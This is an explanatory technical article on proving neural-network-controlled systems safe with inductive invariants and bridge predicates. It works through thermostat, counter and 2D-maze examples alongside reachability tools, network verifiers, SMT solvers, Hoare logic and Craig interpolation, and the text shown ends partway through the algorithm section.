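# Proving neural-network-controlled systems safe with inductive invariants and bridge predicates

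## How a controlled loop is proved safe for all time

In a neural-network-controlled system, a neural network chooses the actions of a physical system such as a car, an aircraft or a heated room. The network reads the system's state and outputs an action, the system moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Engineers usually train the network on examples or by trial and error, which produces a large set of numbers that nobody can check by reading. Tests cover only the runs that someone tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the system is safe from every permitted starting state and, in the strongest case, at every later moment.

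A standard way to prove a system safe for all time is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave and that contains every starting state but no unsafe state. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) applies this method to control loops that contain a neural network.

### The loop as a formula

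Take a room with an electric heater and a very small neural network as its thermostat. The state s is the room temperature in degrees Celsius. Every ten minutes the network reads s and sets the heater power a, where 0 means off and 1 means full power. Until the next reading the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the 10 degrees outdoors, and the heater adds up to 1.5 degrees. With s′ for the temperature at the next reading,

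s′ = s − 0.1(s − 10) + 1.5a = 0.9s + 1 + 1.5a.

The network has two hidden neurons. Each is a ReLU, a unit that passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

a = ReLU(21 − s) − ReLU(20 − s).

This network runs the heater at full power at 20 degrees or below and switches it off at 21 or above. Between those temperatures, the power falls linearly as the temperature rises.

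The network is the controller, a function f with a = f(s), and the room is the environment. In the terms that Zhou and Tripakis use, the controller is stateless and the environment is stateful: whatever carries over from one step to the next sits in s. The action a is only a temporary quantity, since f(s) could replace it everywhere. Two formulas describe one step of the loop. Net(s, a) stands for a = f(s), and Env(s, a, s′) stands for the equation of the room. Joined by "and", written ∧, they form the transition relation, which holds for exactly those pairs of states s and s′ where s′ can follow s:

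Net(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′).

Env is a relation and need not be a function. If the outdoor temperature may be anywhere between 9 and 11 degrees at each step, one state and action allow a range of next states, and the proof has to cover all of them. Zhou and Tripakis also require every state-action pair to have at least one next state. Without that rule, a faulty model could pass the checks below just because some of its states have no next state.

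### Invariants and inductive invariants

A run of the loop is an endless sequence of states. The first state satisfies a start condition, Init, and each later state follows from the one before by the transition relation. A state is reachable if some run passes through it. A safety property, Safe, is a condition that every reachable state must satisfy. An invariant is any condition that every reachable state does satisfy, so proving the loop safe means proving that Safe is an invariant. Suppose the room starts between 20.2 and 20.4 degrees and must never fall below 20 degrees, so Safe is s ≥ 20.

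Checking Safe on the reachable states directly would require a description of all of them, which is seldom available. The inductive method asks for a condition Inv that meets three requirements, with ⇒ for "implies":

- Start: Init(s) ⇒ Inv(s).
- Inductiveness: Inv(s) ∧ Net(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′).
- Safety: Inv(s) ⇒ Safe(s).

These three conditions prove by induction that the system is always safe. In any run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the start condition ensures that s₀ is in Inv. If a state of the run is in Inv, inductiveness ensures that the next state is too. So every state is in Inv, however long the run, and the safety requirement ensures that each one is safe. None of the three formulas involves time, and only the inductiveness condition involves a transition, which is a single step of the system.

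The natural first candidate for Inv is Safe itself, but it is often not inductive. In the heated room, s ≥ 20 is a true invariant. Between 20 and 21 degrees, the network and room equations combine to s′ = 32.5 − 0.6s, which maps the starting interval from 20.2 to 20.4 into the narrower interval from 20.26 to 20.38, so the temperature never leaves the starting interval. But s ≥ 20 is not inductive, because at 21 degrees the network switches the heater off and the next reading is 19.9. No run reaches 21 degrees, but an inductive condition must still hold after one step from every state that satisfies it, reachable or not.

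A stronger condition fixes this by excluding the problematic states. If Inv is 20 ≤ s ≤ 20.5, the combined formula gives a next temperature between 20.2 and 20.5, which is inside the same interval. The interval contains every starting temperature and no temperature below 20, so all three requirements hold and the room is always safe.

A failed inductiveness check therefore does not show that the system is unsafe, since the candidate may include too many states. A safe loop always has at least one inductive invariant, because its set of reachable states meets all three requirements. Zhou and Tripakis describe finding one automatically as hard and, in general, undecidable. Their method takes a candidate invariant as given and concentrates on inductiveness, normally the hardest of the three requirements to check.

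The answer also depends on the model of the environment. If the outdoor temperature varies between 9 and 11 degrees, a room at exactly 20 can jump to 20.6, so the interval from 20 to 20.5 is no longer inductive. The interval from 20 to 20.6 is inductive, because from any temperature in it, the next one lies between 20.04 and 20.6.

### Reachability analysis and its growing errors

Most existing tools for neural-network-controlled systems instead use reachability analysis, which computes, step by step, a set containing every state the system can be in. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual cycle for a continuous-time system. The tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states. It then holds the action constant until the next control step, as the real controller does, and propagates the set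 through the differential equation for that interval. The resulting set is the input to the next cycle. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last moment computed.

The computed set is nearly always larger than the true one, because the exact image of a set under a nonlinear system is too hard to calculate. The method remains sound because the larger set still contains every state a real run can reach, but the excess carries over into the next step. The heated room shows how quickly the excess can grow. Over the starting interval, the heater power lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest temperature with the lowest power, which gives 0.9 × 20.2 + 1 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 20.08, and the highest temperature with the highest power, which gives 20.56. Repeating the calculation produces the middle column below.

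| Step | Interval arithmetic | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.20 to 20.40 | 20.20 to 20.40 |
| 1 | 20.08 to 20.56 | 20.26 to 20.38 |
| 2 | 19.73 to 20.88 | 20.27 to 20.34 |
| 3 | 18.93 to 21.30 | 20.29 to 20.34 |

The true interval shrinks at every step, while the computed one more than doubles in each of the first two. By step 2 the computed interval extends below 20 degrees, so the analysis can no longer prove the room safe, even though it is. Interval arithmetic keeps separate ranges for s and a and ignores the fact that s determines a. It therefore combines the coldest room with the weakest heating, which never occur together because the network heats hardest when the room is cold.

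In several dimensions, precision is also lost because the true image of a box is often tilted or curved, and a tool that encloses it in a new box adds corners full of states that no run visits. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Cutting the initial set into small pieces reduces it, but the computation required can grow steeply with the time horizon. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), which treats ordinary differential equations without any network, reports a problem that needed at most 10 initial boxes and under 0.31 seconds for horizons up to 2, but 56 boxes and about 20 seconds for a horizon of 4. On another problem in the same experiments, the computation required hardly changed.

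Better tools use richer descriptions of a set. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists polytopes, zonotopes (boxes whose sides may slant) and Taylor models (a polynomial plus an error interval), and notes that all of them can still lose enough precision for a proof to fail. Their own method solves an equation for the best possible reachable set, but when the controller is a neural network they bound its output with a network verifier, which reintroduces some of the overestimation. Another remedy is to analyse several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete reachability, which encloses the set afresh after every step, from symbolic reachability, which encodes two or more steps in one larger optimisation problem and so retains the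 links between them.

None of this determines when a tool may stop, so most tools stop at a time the user fixes in advance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), however, allows an infinite horizon in its definition of certified safety if the set computed for one step lies wholly inside the set for the previous step and everything computed so far is safe. The analysis has then found an inductive invariant. This happens at step 1 in the exact column of the table, but not at any step shown in the interval column, where the sets only grow.

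Zhou and Tripakis ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, for 50 steps on nine networks that steer a point across a plane. Every run finished within seconds, and each tool certified all but two of the networks. Both tools failed on one network, and each failed on one other, although an inductive invariant shows that all three are safe. The tools failed because they overestimated the set of reachable states, and more computing time at the same settings would not have helped.

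### Where the tools stand in 2026

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds a yearly friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, with a category for neural network control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on twelve benchmarks. Every benchmark has a fixed time window, from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for a spacecraft approaching another to dock, so even solving all twelve would not prove any of the systems safe for all time.

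Within their time windows, the tools do well. CORA verified or refuted 21 of the 23 problem instances in its results, and CROWN-Reach 21 of 22. On a quadrotor problem, CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. CORA verified the cart-pole problem, in which a moving cart balances a pole, only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 percent of its width in each dimension. immrax, which settled six instances, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals, an assumption that changed the answer on some benchmarks.

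Two failures are relevant to verification over long horizons. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which requires 500 passes through the network and the physics. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the computed sets too large for most tools. No tool verified the docking problem as posed, though JuliaReach succeeded once its developers halved the range of initial velocities. The spacecraft looks stable in simulation, yet CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a speed limit that rises with distance. This condition is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. But the growth of CORA's reachable set suggests that accumulated error also contributes.

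All of this concerns small controllers, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The list of solved and unsolved instances has barely changed since 2025. The clearest progress is in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on one problem, a cart with a rotating weight, from 232 seconds to 66.

### What a network verifier does

An inductive proof covers a single step instead of a long chain of them, but that step still includes the network's computation. Two kinds of program can help with it. A network verifier takes a region of inputs, usually a box, and a claim about the network's outputs, and tries to prove the claim for every input in the region. The simplest method propagates intervals through the network layer by layer.

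The thermostat is small enough to do this by hand. Let the temperature lie between 19 and 21 degrees.

1. The first neuron receives 21 − s, which lies between 0 and 2. ReLU leaves this range as it is.
2. The second neuron receives 20 − s, between −1 and 1. ReLU cuts off the negative part and leaves 0 to 1.
3. The output is the first neuron minus the second. Its smallest conceivable value is 0 − 1 = −1, and its largest is 2 − 0 = 2.

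So the method bounds the heater power between −1 and 2, while the true range is 0 to 1. For the power to reach −1, the first neuron would have to output 0, which happens at 21 degrees, while the second outputs 1, which happens at 19, and no single temperature produces both. Each neuron's range is exact on its own. The error comes from the last step, which treats the two neurons as independent.

Modern verifiers keep track of the dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines in its input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the technique for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this type. If a ReLU's input x ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, then

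αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line and needs no approximation. In the thermostat the first neuron is exactly 21 − s. The second lies between α(20 − s) and ½(21 − s). Subtracting gives

½(21 − s) ≤ a ≤ (21 − s) − α(20 − s).

The left side is at least 0 for temperatures up to 21. With α = 1, the temperature cancels out and the right side is 1, so both bounds are now exact. With α = 0, the upper bound would have been 2 again, which is why α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes instead of keeping them fixed.

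The result is rarely this neat for larger networks, so the verifier splits the input region into pieces. Splitting tightens even plain interval bounds. From 20 to 21 degrees, the second neuron is always 0, and the intervals give the exact power range of 0 to 1. From 19 to 20 degrees, they give 0 to 2, which removes the false lower bound of −1. Halving that piece again lowers the upper bound to 1.5. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN repeats this process, discarding every piece on which the bounds already prove the claim and splitting the rest, with tens of thousands of pieces handled at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for inputs that violate the claim, so that it doesn't keep splitting when the claim is false. It isn't guaranteed to finish in reasonable time because, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem.

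### What an SMT solver does

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) is a general program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it has a solution. Z3 is a well-known one. To prove inductiveness with it, one asks for a counterexample, a step that begins inside Inv and ends outside:

Inv(s) ∧ Net(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ∧ not Inv(s′).

If no values of s, a and s′ satisfy this formula, inductiveness holds. Otherwise, the solver returns values that do, which show the user a step that breaks the candidate.

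For the thermostat, Inv is 20 ≤ s ≤ 20.5. Each ReLU is either on or off, so two neurons give four combinations. Only one matters in this interval, with the first neuron on and the second off, so a = 21 − s and s′ = 32.5 − 0.6s. For s′ to fall below 20, s would have to exceed 20.83. For s′ to rise above 20.5, s would have to be below 20. Both contradict Inv, so there is no counterexample and the proof is complete. This proof keeps each temperature paired with its heater power, which interval arithmetic does not.

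Its weakness is that each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations, so a hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. A good solver rules out most of these without checking each one, but as the network grows, the rest soon become too many to check. Li and colleagues add that methods of this kind also scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors and parallel computation.

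### One formula, two kinds of tool

The inductiveness formula contains both Net and Env. An SMT solver handles Env well, including case distinctions and environments that allow several next states, but Zhou and Tripakis found with Z3 that it cannot handle Net once the network grows beyond a modest size. A network verifier is built for Net, but it checks whether inputs in a given region always produce outputs that satisfy a given condition. Inductiveness constrains the next state s′, which in the heated room is 0.9s + 1 + 1.5a, an expression that mixes the network's input s with its output a.

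Zhou and Tripakis tried two ways of putting such questions to network verifiers. Stating the environment as a constraint on inputs and outputs failed because the verifiers did not accept arithmetic that combined inputs with outputs. Building the environment into the network as extra layers failed because the verifiers lacked the necessary operations, even one as simple as adding the network's input to its output. An environment with several possible next states is also harder to build in as layers, since a network computes one output for each input. Some newer verifiers accept the environment as part of the computation, which removes part of the obstacle. Zhou and Tripakis chose to split the formula in two and join the halves with an intermediate condition, the bridge predicate, so that a network verifier handles Net alone and an SMT solver handles Env alone.

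## A four-state counter: why the bridge must mention both state and action

The bridge predicate is easiest to understand on a system small enough to check by hand. Zhou and Tripakis use a counter that should run through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then start again. The state s is an integer and starts at 0. At each step the controller reads s and outputs a number a, and the environment responds to the sign of a:

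- If a ≥ 0, the counter resets, so s′ = 0.
- If a < 0, the counter rises by one, so s′ = s + 1.

The controller outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. For any other s, Zhou and Tripakis allow either output, because the proof will not depend on it. Two ReLUs are enough to build such a controller:

a = 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) − 1.

The counter is safe as long as 0 ≤ s ≤ 3, and the same condition serves as Inv. This condition is inductive because the loop takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 0. The proof doesn't need a bridge, but the counter is a useful example because it has so few states and actions that we can list everything a bridge allows.

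### Two conditions in place of one

Zhou and Tripakis replace the inductiveness requirement with two conditions on the bridge, which must hold for all values of s, a and s′:

- Network condition: Inv(s) ∧ Net(s, a) ⇒ Bridge(s, a).
- Environment condition: Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′).

The network condition does not contain Env, and the environment condition does not contain Net. Each is trivial to satisfy alone, because a bridge that is always true satisfies the network condition and a bridge that is never true satisfies the environment condition. The difficulty is finding a bridge that satisfies both.

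The method is sound, meaning that any bridge passing both conditions proves Inv is inductive. Take any step of the loop that starts inside Inv, with state s, action a and next state s′. Since Inv(s) and Net(s, a) hold, the network condition gives Bridge(s, a). Since Env(s, a, s′) also holds, the environment condition gives Inv(s′).

The bridge method is also complete, meaning that if Inv is inductive, some bridge passes both conditions. One such bridge is Inv(s) ∧ Net(s, a). The network condition then has the same formula on both sides, so it holds trivially, and the environment condition is exactly the inductiveness requirement, which holds by assumption.

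If a particular bridge fails, Inv does not necessarily fail, because another bridge may work. The failed check does not show whether the bridge or Inv is at fault.

### Why a condition on the action alone fails

Network verifiers bound a network's outputs, so a natural first attempt is an output-only bridge, a condition on a and nothing else. Zhou and Tripakis call this kind naive. Over the four states in Inv the controller outputs both −1 and 1, so the network condition requires the bridge to hold for both values. The strongest output-only bridge is therefore, with ∨ for "or",

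a = −1 ∨ a = 1.

We only need to test this bridge, because every other output-only bridge that satisfies the network condition is weaker. A weaker bridge holds for all the same state-action pairs and more, and the environment condition must cover every pair for which the bridge holds.

The test fails at s = 3 and a = −1, where the counter rises to 4. The controller never outputs −1 at s = 3, but the bridge places no condition on s, so it allows this pair. It also allows s = 100 with a = −1.

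Adding Inv to the bridge gets rid of the state 100:

0 ≤ s ≤ 3 ∧ (a = −1 ∨ a = 1).

This condition holds for eight state-action pairs. The table lists where each of them leads and which action the controller really takes.

| State s | Next state if a = −1 | Next state if a = 1 | Controller's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the eight pairs lead back into Inv. The exception is still s = 3 with a = −1, and adding Inv could not remove it because state 3 is in Inv.

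A working bridge for the counter has to link the action to the state, not just constrain each separately. Suppose a bridge has the form P(s) ∧ Q(a). The controller outputs 1 at state 3, so P must hold for 3. It outputs −1 at state 2, so Q must hold for −1. The bridge then also holds for s = 3 and a = −1. Interval arithmetic failed on the thermostat for the same reason, when it combined the coldest room with the weakest heating.

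Some loops have an output-only bridge. If the controller output 1 in every state, the bridge a = 1 would satisfy both conditions, because a reset leads to 0 from every state. The heated room has no such bridge, because its next temperature is 0.9s + 1 + 1.5a, and without a limit on s, no range of heater powers can keep that between 20 and 20.5 degrees.

### A bridge that works

A state-action bridge, which Zhou and Tripakis call generalized, is a condition on both s and a. Theirs for the counter is

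(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 ∧ a = −1) ∨ (s = 3 ∧ a = 1).

The network condition holds because these are exactly the controller's outputs inside Inv. The environment condition has two cases. If s is 0, 1 or 2 and a is −1, the next state is 1, 2 or 3. If s is 3 and a is 1, the next state is 0. All of these states are in Inv.

Zhou and Tripakis present this bridge as evidence that one can do better than Inv ∧ Net. It is certainly shorter, since it leaves out the clause about states below 0 and above 3. Logically, though, it is equivalent to Inv ∧ Net, because both formulas hold for the same four state-action pairs. A bridge that really is weaker would be

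0 ≤ s ≤ 3 ∧ (s ≤ 2 ∨ a ≥ 0).

Here the action can take any value in states 0, 1 and 2, but must be non-negative in state 3. The environment condition still holds, because a non-negative action resets the counter to 0, and a negative action is possible only in states 0, 1 and 2, where it moves the counter to 1, 2 or 3.

This bridge simplifies the network condition to f(3) ≥ 0, which can be checked with a single evaluation of the network, whatever its size. The same bridge proves the safety of every other controller with a non-negative output at 3, including one that resets at every step and never counts. That controller is still safe because the safety property does not require counting.

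### The strongest and the weakest bridge

Both bridges above lie in a range, and we can calculate both ends of it. A bridge satisfies the network condition exactly when Inv ∧ Net implies the bridge, so the lower end is Inv ∧ Net, the strongest possible bridge.

For the other end, take the environment condition and move Env to the right-hand side. It then requires that, wherever the bridge holds, every next state that Env allows satisfies Inv. Write this requirement as a condition on s and a:

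W(s, a): for every s′, Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′).

A bridge passes the environment condition exactly when it implies W. Since W implies itself, it is the weakest condition that passes. Together, the two results say that a condition on s and a is a bridge exactly when

Inv ∧ Net ⇒ Bridge ⇒ W.

For the counter, W takes two lines to work out. If a ≥ 0, the next state is 0, which is in Inv for every s. If a < 0, the next state is s + 1, which lies between 0 and 3 exactly when s lies between −1 and 2. The weakest bridge is therefore

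a ≥ 0 ∨ −1 ≤ s ≤ 2.

This formula depends only on the environment and Inv, not on the network. It includes the state −1, which is outside Inv, because an increment from −1 leads to 0. This is harmless because the network condition applies only to states in Inv.

In the table above, the strongest bridge holds only for the four pairs the controller produces, and the weakest holds for all but the pair that leads to 4. A bridge may include or omit the other three pairs, which are a = 1 in states 0, 1 and 2, so there are 2³ = 8 different bridges over these eight pairs. None of them is output-only, because an output-only condition that allows −1 in state 2 also allows it in state 3.

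If a faulty controller output −1 at state 3, the strongest bridge would contain the pair s = 3, a = −1, but the weakest would still exclude it, so the range of bridges would be empty. In general, a bridge exists exactly when Inv ∧ Net implies W, which is the inductiveness requirement in another form.

The words "for every s′" matter when the environment has several possible next states. Suppose the counter sometimes sticks, so that a negative action either raises s by one or leaves it unchanged. Then both s + 1 and s must be in Inv, and the weakest bridge shrinks to a ≥ 0 ∨ 0 ≤ s ≤ 2. It no longer includes the state −1 for negative actions, because the counter could stay there, outside Inv.

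For the heated room, with Inv as 20 ≤ s ≤ 20.5, the weakest bridge is

20 ≤ 0.9s + 1 + 1.5a ≤ 20.5.

Solving this for a gives a range of permitted heater powers that changes with the temperature. At 20 degrees the power has to be between about 0.67 and 1, and at 20.5 degrees between about 0.37 and 0.7. The thermostat outputs 1 and 0.5 at these temperatures, so both outputs are allowed, though the one at 20 degrees is barely within its range. The weakest bridge can therefore be read as a rule about which actions are safe in which states. Such a rule is called a control envelope, and the proof about adaptive cruise control starts from one.

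### Hoare's rule for two statements in a row

Programmers used conditions of this kind long before anyone verified neural networks. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P holds before the program Q runs, then R holds when Q finishes. His rule of composition covers two programs that run one after the other:

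If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R.

One pass through a control loop is a program with two statements. The controller computes a := f(s), and then the environment replaces s with the next state. If Inv is both P and R, the intermediate assertion R₁ is the bridge, the two premises are the network condition and the environment condition, and the conclusion is that Inv is inductive.

Hoare's other rules explain why a range of bridges works. His axiom of assignment lets us reason backwards from the result. For R to hold after x := e, R with e in place of x must hold before. In the heated room, the environment's statement is s := 0.9s + 1 + 1.5a. Substituting that expression for s in 20 ≤ s ≤ 20.5 gives the weakest bridge without a search. His rules of consequence let us replace a precondition with a stronger one and a result with a weaker one, so every predicate between the strongest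 and weakest bridges also works. Hoare's original assignment axiom assumes that a statement has one outcome, so an environment with several possible outcomes needs the "for every s′" version.

One could continue backwards through the controller's statement as well. Substituting f(s) for a gives

20 ≤ 0.9s + 1 + 1.5f(s) ≤ 20.5,

a condition on s alone that Inv has to imply. This is the original inductiveness question, with the whole network inside it. Working backwards is cheap through the physics and becomes expensive when it reaches the network, so the point between the two statements is a sensible place to stop.

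Hoare also has a rule for loops, in which a condition that the loop body preserves still holds when the loop ends. It doesn't help directly here because his notation, as he points out, covers only programs that finish, and a controller is supposed to run indefinitely.

His remark about maintenance is more useful in practice: one may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. If the bridge is the criterion, an engineer who retrains the network has to recheck only the network condition. The proof of the environment condition still holds, because that condition does not involve the network.

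### Craig's interpolation theorem

Logicians have a general theorem about intermediate conditions. William Craig proved it in 1957, when program proofs were not yet a subject. Craig, in *Three uses of the Herbrand-Gentzen theorem*, was working on what a logical system is able to define. The theorem states that if a formula A implies a formula C, there is a formula between them, an interpolant, with three properties:

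- A implies the interpolant.
- The interpolant implies C.
- Apart from logical symbols, the interpolant contains only symbols that occur in both A and C.

Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, gives a version of interpolation for formulas with arithmetic, where the interpolant may also use symbols such as + and ≤. He shows that the intermediate assertions in a program proof are interpolants.

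To apply this to the bridge, let A be Inv(s) ∧ Net(s, a) and let C be Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′). Inductiveness is then the implication from A to C, and the interpolant's first two properties are the network condition and the environment condition. A and C share the variables s and a, so the theorem guarantees a condition over both. It does not guarantee one over a alone, and the counter shows that one need not exist. If the environment did not depend on s, for example because the controller's output was itself the next state, A and C would share only a, and every inductive Inv would have an output-only bridge.

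The structure of the range also has a counterpart in logic. For propositional logic, where formulas combine simple true-or-false statements, Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025) prove in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* that joining two interpolants with "and" or "or" gives another interpolant. The same short argument works for bridges, so a bridge found from the physics and one found from the network's outputs can be joined either way to give another bridge.

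For a formula as simple as a = f(s), the theorem adds little, because A contains only common variables and is already an interpolant. The theorem adds more when A encodes the network neuron by neuron, as an SMT solver's input normally does. Each neuron then has its own variable, which occurs in A but not in C, so the interpolant cannot contain it.

Rümmer describes a classical way to find interpolants for linear inequalities. One multiplies the inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them up until they contradict each other, then keeps only the part of the sum that came from A. The thermostat is small enough to try this. Write n₁ and n₂ for the outputs of its two neurons, and suppose that the next temperature could fall below 20. Between 20 and 20.5 degrees, A supplies these inequalities:

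1. a ≥ n₁ − n₂, from the output of the network. Multiply by 1.5.
2. n₁ ≥ 21 − s, from the first neuron. Multiply by 1.5.
3. n₂ ≤ 0, from the second neuron, which is off in this range. Multiply by 1.5.
4. s ≤ 20.5, from Inv. Multiply by 0.6.

In the sum both neuron variables cancel, which leaves

0.9s + 1.5a ≥ 19.2.

The next temperature is this quantity plus 1, so it is at least 20.2, and the supposed fall below 20 is impossible. The same procedure for a rise above 20.5 gives 0.9s + 1.5a ≤ 19.5. Joined by "and", the two results form a bridge with no neurons in it:

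19.2 ≤ 0.9s + 1.5a ≤ 19.5.

It is slightly stronger than the weakest bridge, which in this notation has 19 in place of 19.2.

The multipliers, however, come from a finished proof that no counterexample exists, so extracting the bridge requires first proving inductiveness with the network and the environment in the same formula. For software, extracting interpolants from a finished proof is still useful. Rümmer explains that a tool proves a program correct for a few passes through a loop, extracts interpolants from that proof, and tries them as candidate invariants for any number of passes. In his example, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, two passes through the loop yield conditions such as b ≥ 1, where b is one of the program's variables. A single inductiveness check has no further passes to cover, so a bridge extracted from its proof is no longer needed. Zhou and Tripakis therefore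 need a way to build the bridge before the proof, which they do by splitting the state space.

### Why completeness is cheap

Completeness is a weaker result than it sounds, because its proof relies on the bridge Inv ∧ Net, which puts the entire network back into the environment condition. An SMT solver would have to solve the same formula it could not handle in the first place. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge this and look for a bridge that stays manageable.

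The weakest bridge makes the environment condition true by definition and leaves the full inductiveness question to the network condition instead. The two extremes still differ in practice, because the strongest bridge is as large as the network, while the weakest is only as large as the physics and the invariant. For the counter, the weakest bridge fits on one line and needs one evaluation of the network. For the heated room it is also short, but it adds a multiple of the network's input to a multiple of its output, and the verifiers that Zhou and Tripakis tried would not accept that kind of claim.

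Knowing that an interpolant exists also doesn't tell us how long it is. *The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics* (2025) points out that even in propositional logic, it is a major open problem whether an interpolant of polynomial size always exists, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the original formulas.

A bridge is useful only if the available tools can handle it. For a verifier that takes a range of inputs and returns a range of outputs, the natural candidates are finite lists of boxes, each pairing a range of states with a range of actions. The counter needs two boxes, one for states 0 to 2 and one for state 3.

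The heated room with Inv from 20 to 20.5 degrees has no such bridge, although Inv is inductive. Just above 20 degrees, the heater power is just below 1. In a finite list, some box must cover temperatures arbitrarily close to 20 and also a slightly higher temperature, 20 + w. That box must also contain powers arbitrarily close to 1, so it pairs 20 + w with almost full power, and the next temperature comes arbitrarily close to 20.5 + 0.9w, which is above 20.5. Smaller boxes reduce the excess but never remove it, so a search that keeps cutting boxes would run forever. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that their search is not guaranteed to terminate.

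The real loop takes 20 degrees to exactly 20.5, the edge of Inv, which leaves no room for error. A slightly larger invariant, from 20 to 20.6 degrees, is also inductive, and the loop maps it into the range from 20.14 to 20.5. Six boxes, each 0.1 degrees wide, are now enough. In the coldest box, the power is between 0.9 and 1, and the next temperature is between 20.35 and 20.59. In the warmest box, the power is between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next temperature is between 20.05 and 20.29. The other four boxes give values between these extremes.

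## A point moving in a plane: building the bridge by splitting the state space

Zhou and Tripakis build their bridges automatically as lists of boxes, each pairing a range of states with a range of actions. Their algorithm starts with the whole candidate invariant as a single box and keeps splitting it into smaller boxes until every box passes a simple test. They tried it on a point that a neural network steers across a plane.

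### The maze

Zhou and Tripakis call the problem a 2D maze, though it has no inner walls. The state is the position of the point, (x, y). At each step the network reads both coordinates and outputs two numbers, a for the horizontal movement and b for the vertical, and the environment moves the point:

x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b.

Four rectangles define the problem.

| Region | x | y |
|---|---|---|
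| Start | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Goal | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Safe | 0.22 to 0.98 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Candidate invariant | 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |

The candidate contains the start region and lies inside the safe region, so the start and safety requirements hold and only inductiveness remains to be proved. The proof does not use the goal. It would succeed even for a controller that outputs a = b = 0 everywhere and never reaches the goal, because a point that stands still never leaves the candidate.

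In the noisy version of the maze, each movement falls short by an unpredictable amount:

x′ = x + 0.1ca and y′ = y + 0.1cb, where c can be any number from 0.5 to 1.

A state and action can now lead to many next states, and the proof has to cover them all. The noise only shortens the step, so the point lands somewhere on the straight line between its old position and the position it would reach without noise. If both ends of that line are in a rectangle, so is everything between them. For any given network, this candidate is therefore inductive in the noisy maze exactly when it is inductive in the one without noise. The noisy experiments test whether the method can handle several possible next states, but the safety problem is no harder for this candidate. Noise that lengthened the step or pushed the point sideways would have been a harder test.

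For each version, Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Each network has two layers, with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer depending on the network.

### What the algorithm does with each box

The algorithm keeps a queue of boxes and a bridge under construction. At the start, the queue holds one box, the whole candidate, and the bridge is empty. The algorithm then takes a box p from the queue and works through these steps:

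1. A network verifier computes a range ψ that contains every output of the network on p. In the maze, ψ consists of a lower and an upper limit for a and the same for b.
2. An SMT solver tests whether every step from a state in p with an action in ψ ends inside Inv. If so, the algorithm adds p ∧ ψ to the bridge and goes on to the next box.
3. If that proof test fails, the solver tests whether every such step ends outside Inv. If so, the algorithm stops and reports that the candidate is not inductive.
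4. If the disproof test fails too, the algorithm halves p along each dimension and puts the four quarters in the queue.

If the queue runs empty, the candidate is inductive and the finished bridge is

(p₁ ∧ ψ₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ ψ₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ ψₙ).

For the first step, Zhou and Tripakis use AutoLiRPA, the part of α,β-CROWN that computes bounds, and do the splitting with their own algorithm. They use Z3 as the SMT solver, and its queries contain no neurons because ψ has already replaced the network with a few numbers.

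### Why the network condition needs no check

The way the algorithm builds the bridge guarantees the network condition, Inv ∧ Net ⇒ Bridge, so no tool has to check it.

The proof starts from the fact that the boxes in the queue and the bridge together always cover Inv. At first, the queue contains only Inv itself. Each step then either moves a box from the queue to the bridge or replaces it with its four quarters, and neither operation loses a state. The covering property is therefore an inductive invariant of the algorithm. When the queue is empty, the boxes of the bridge cover Inv on their own.

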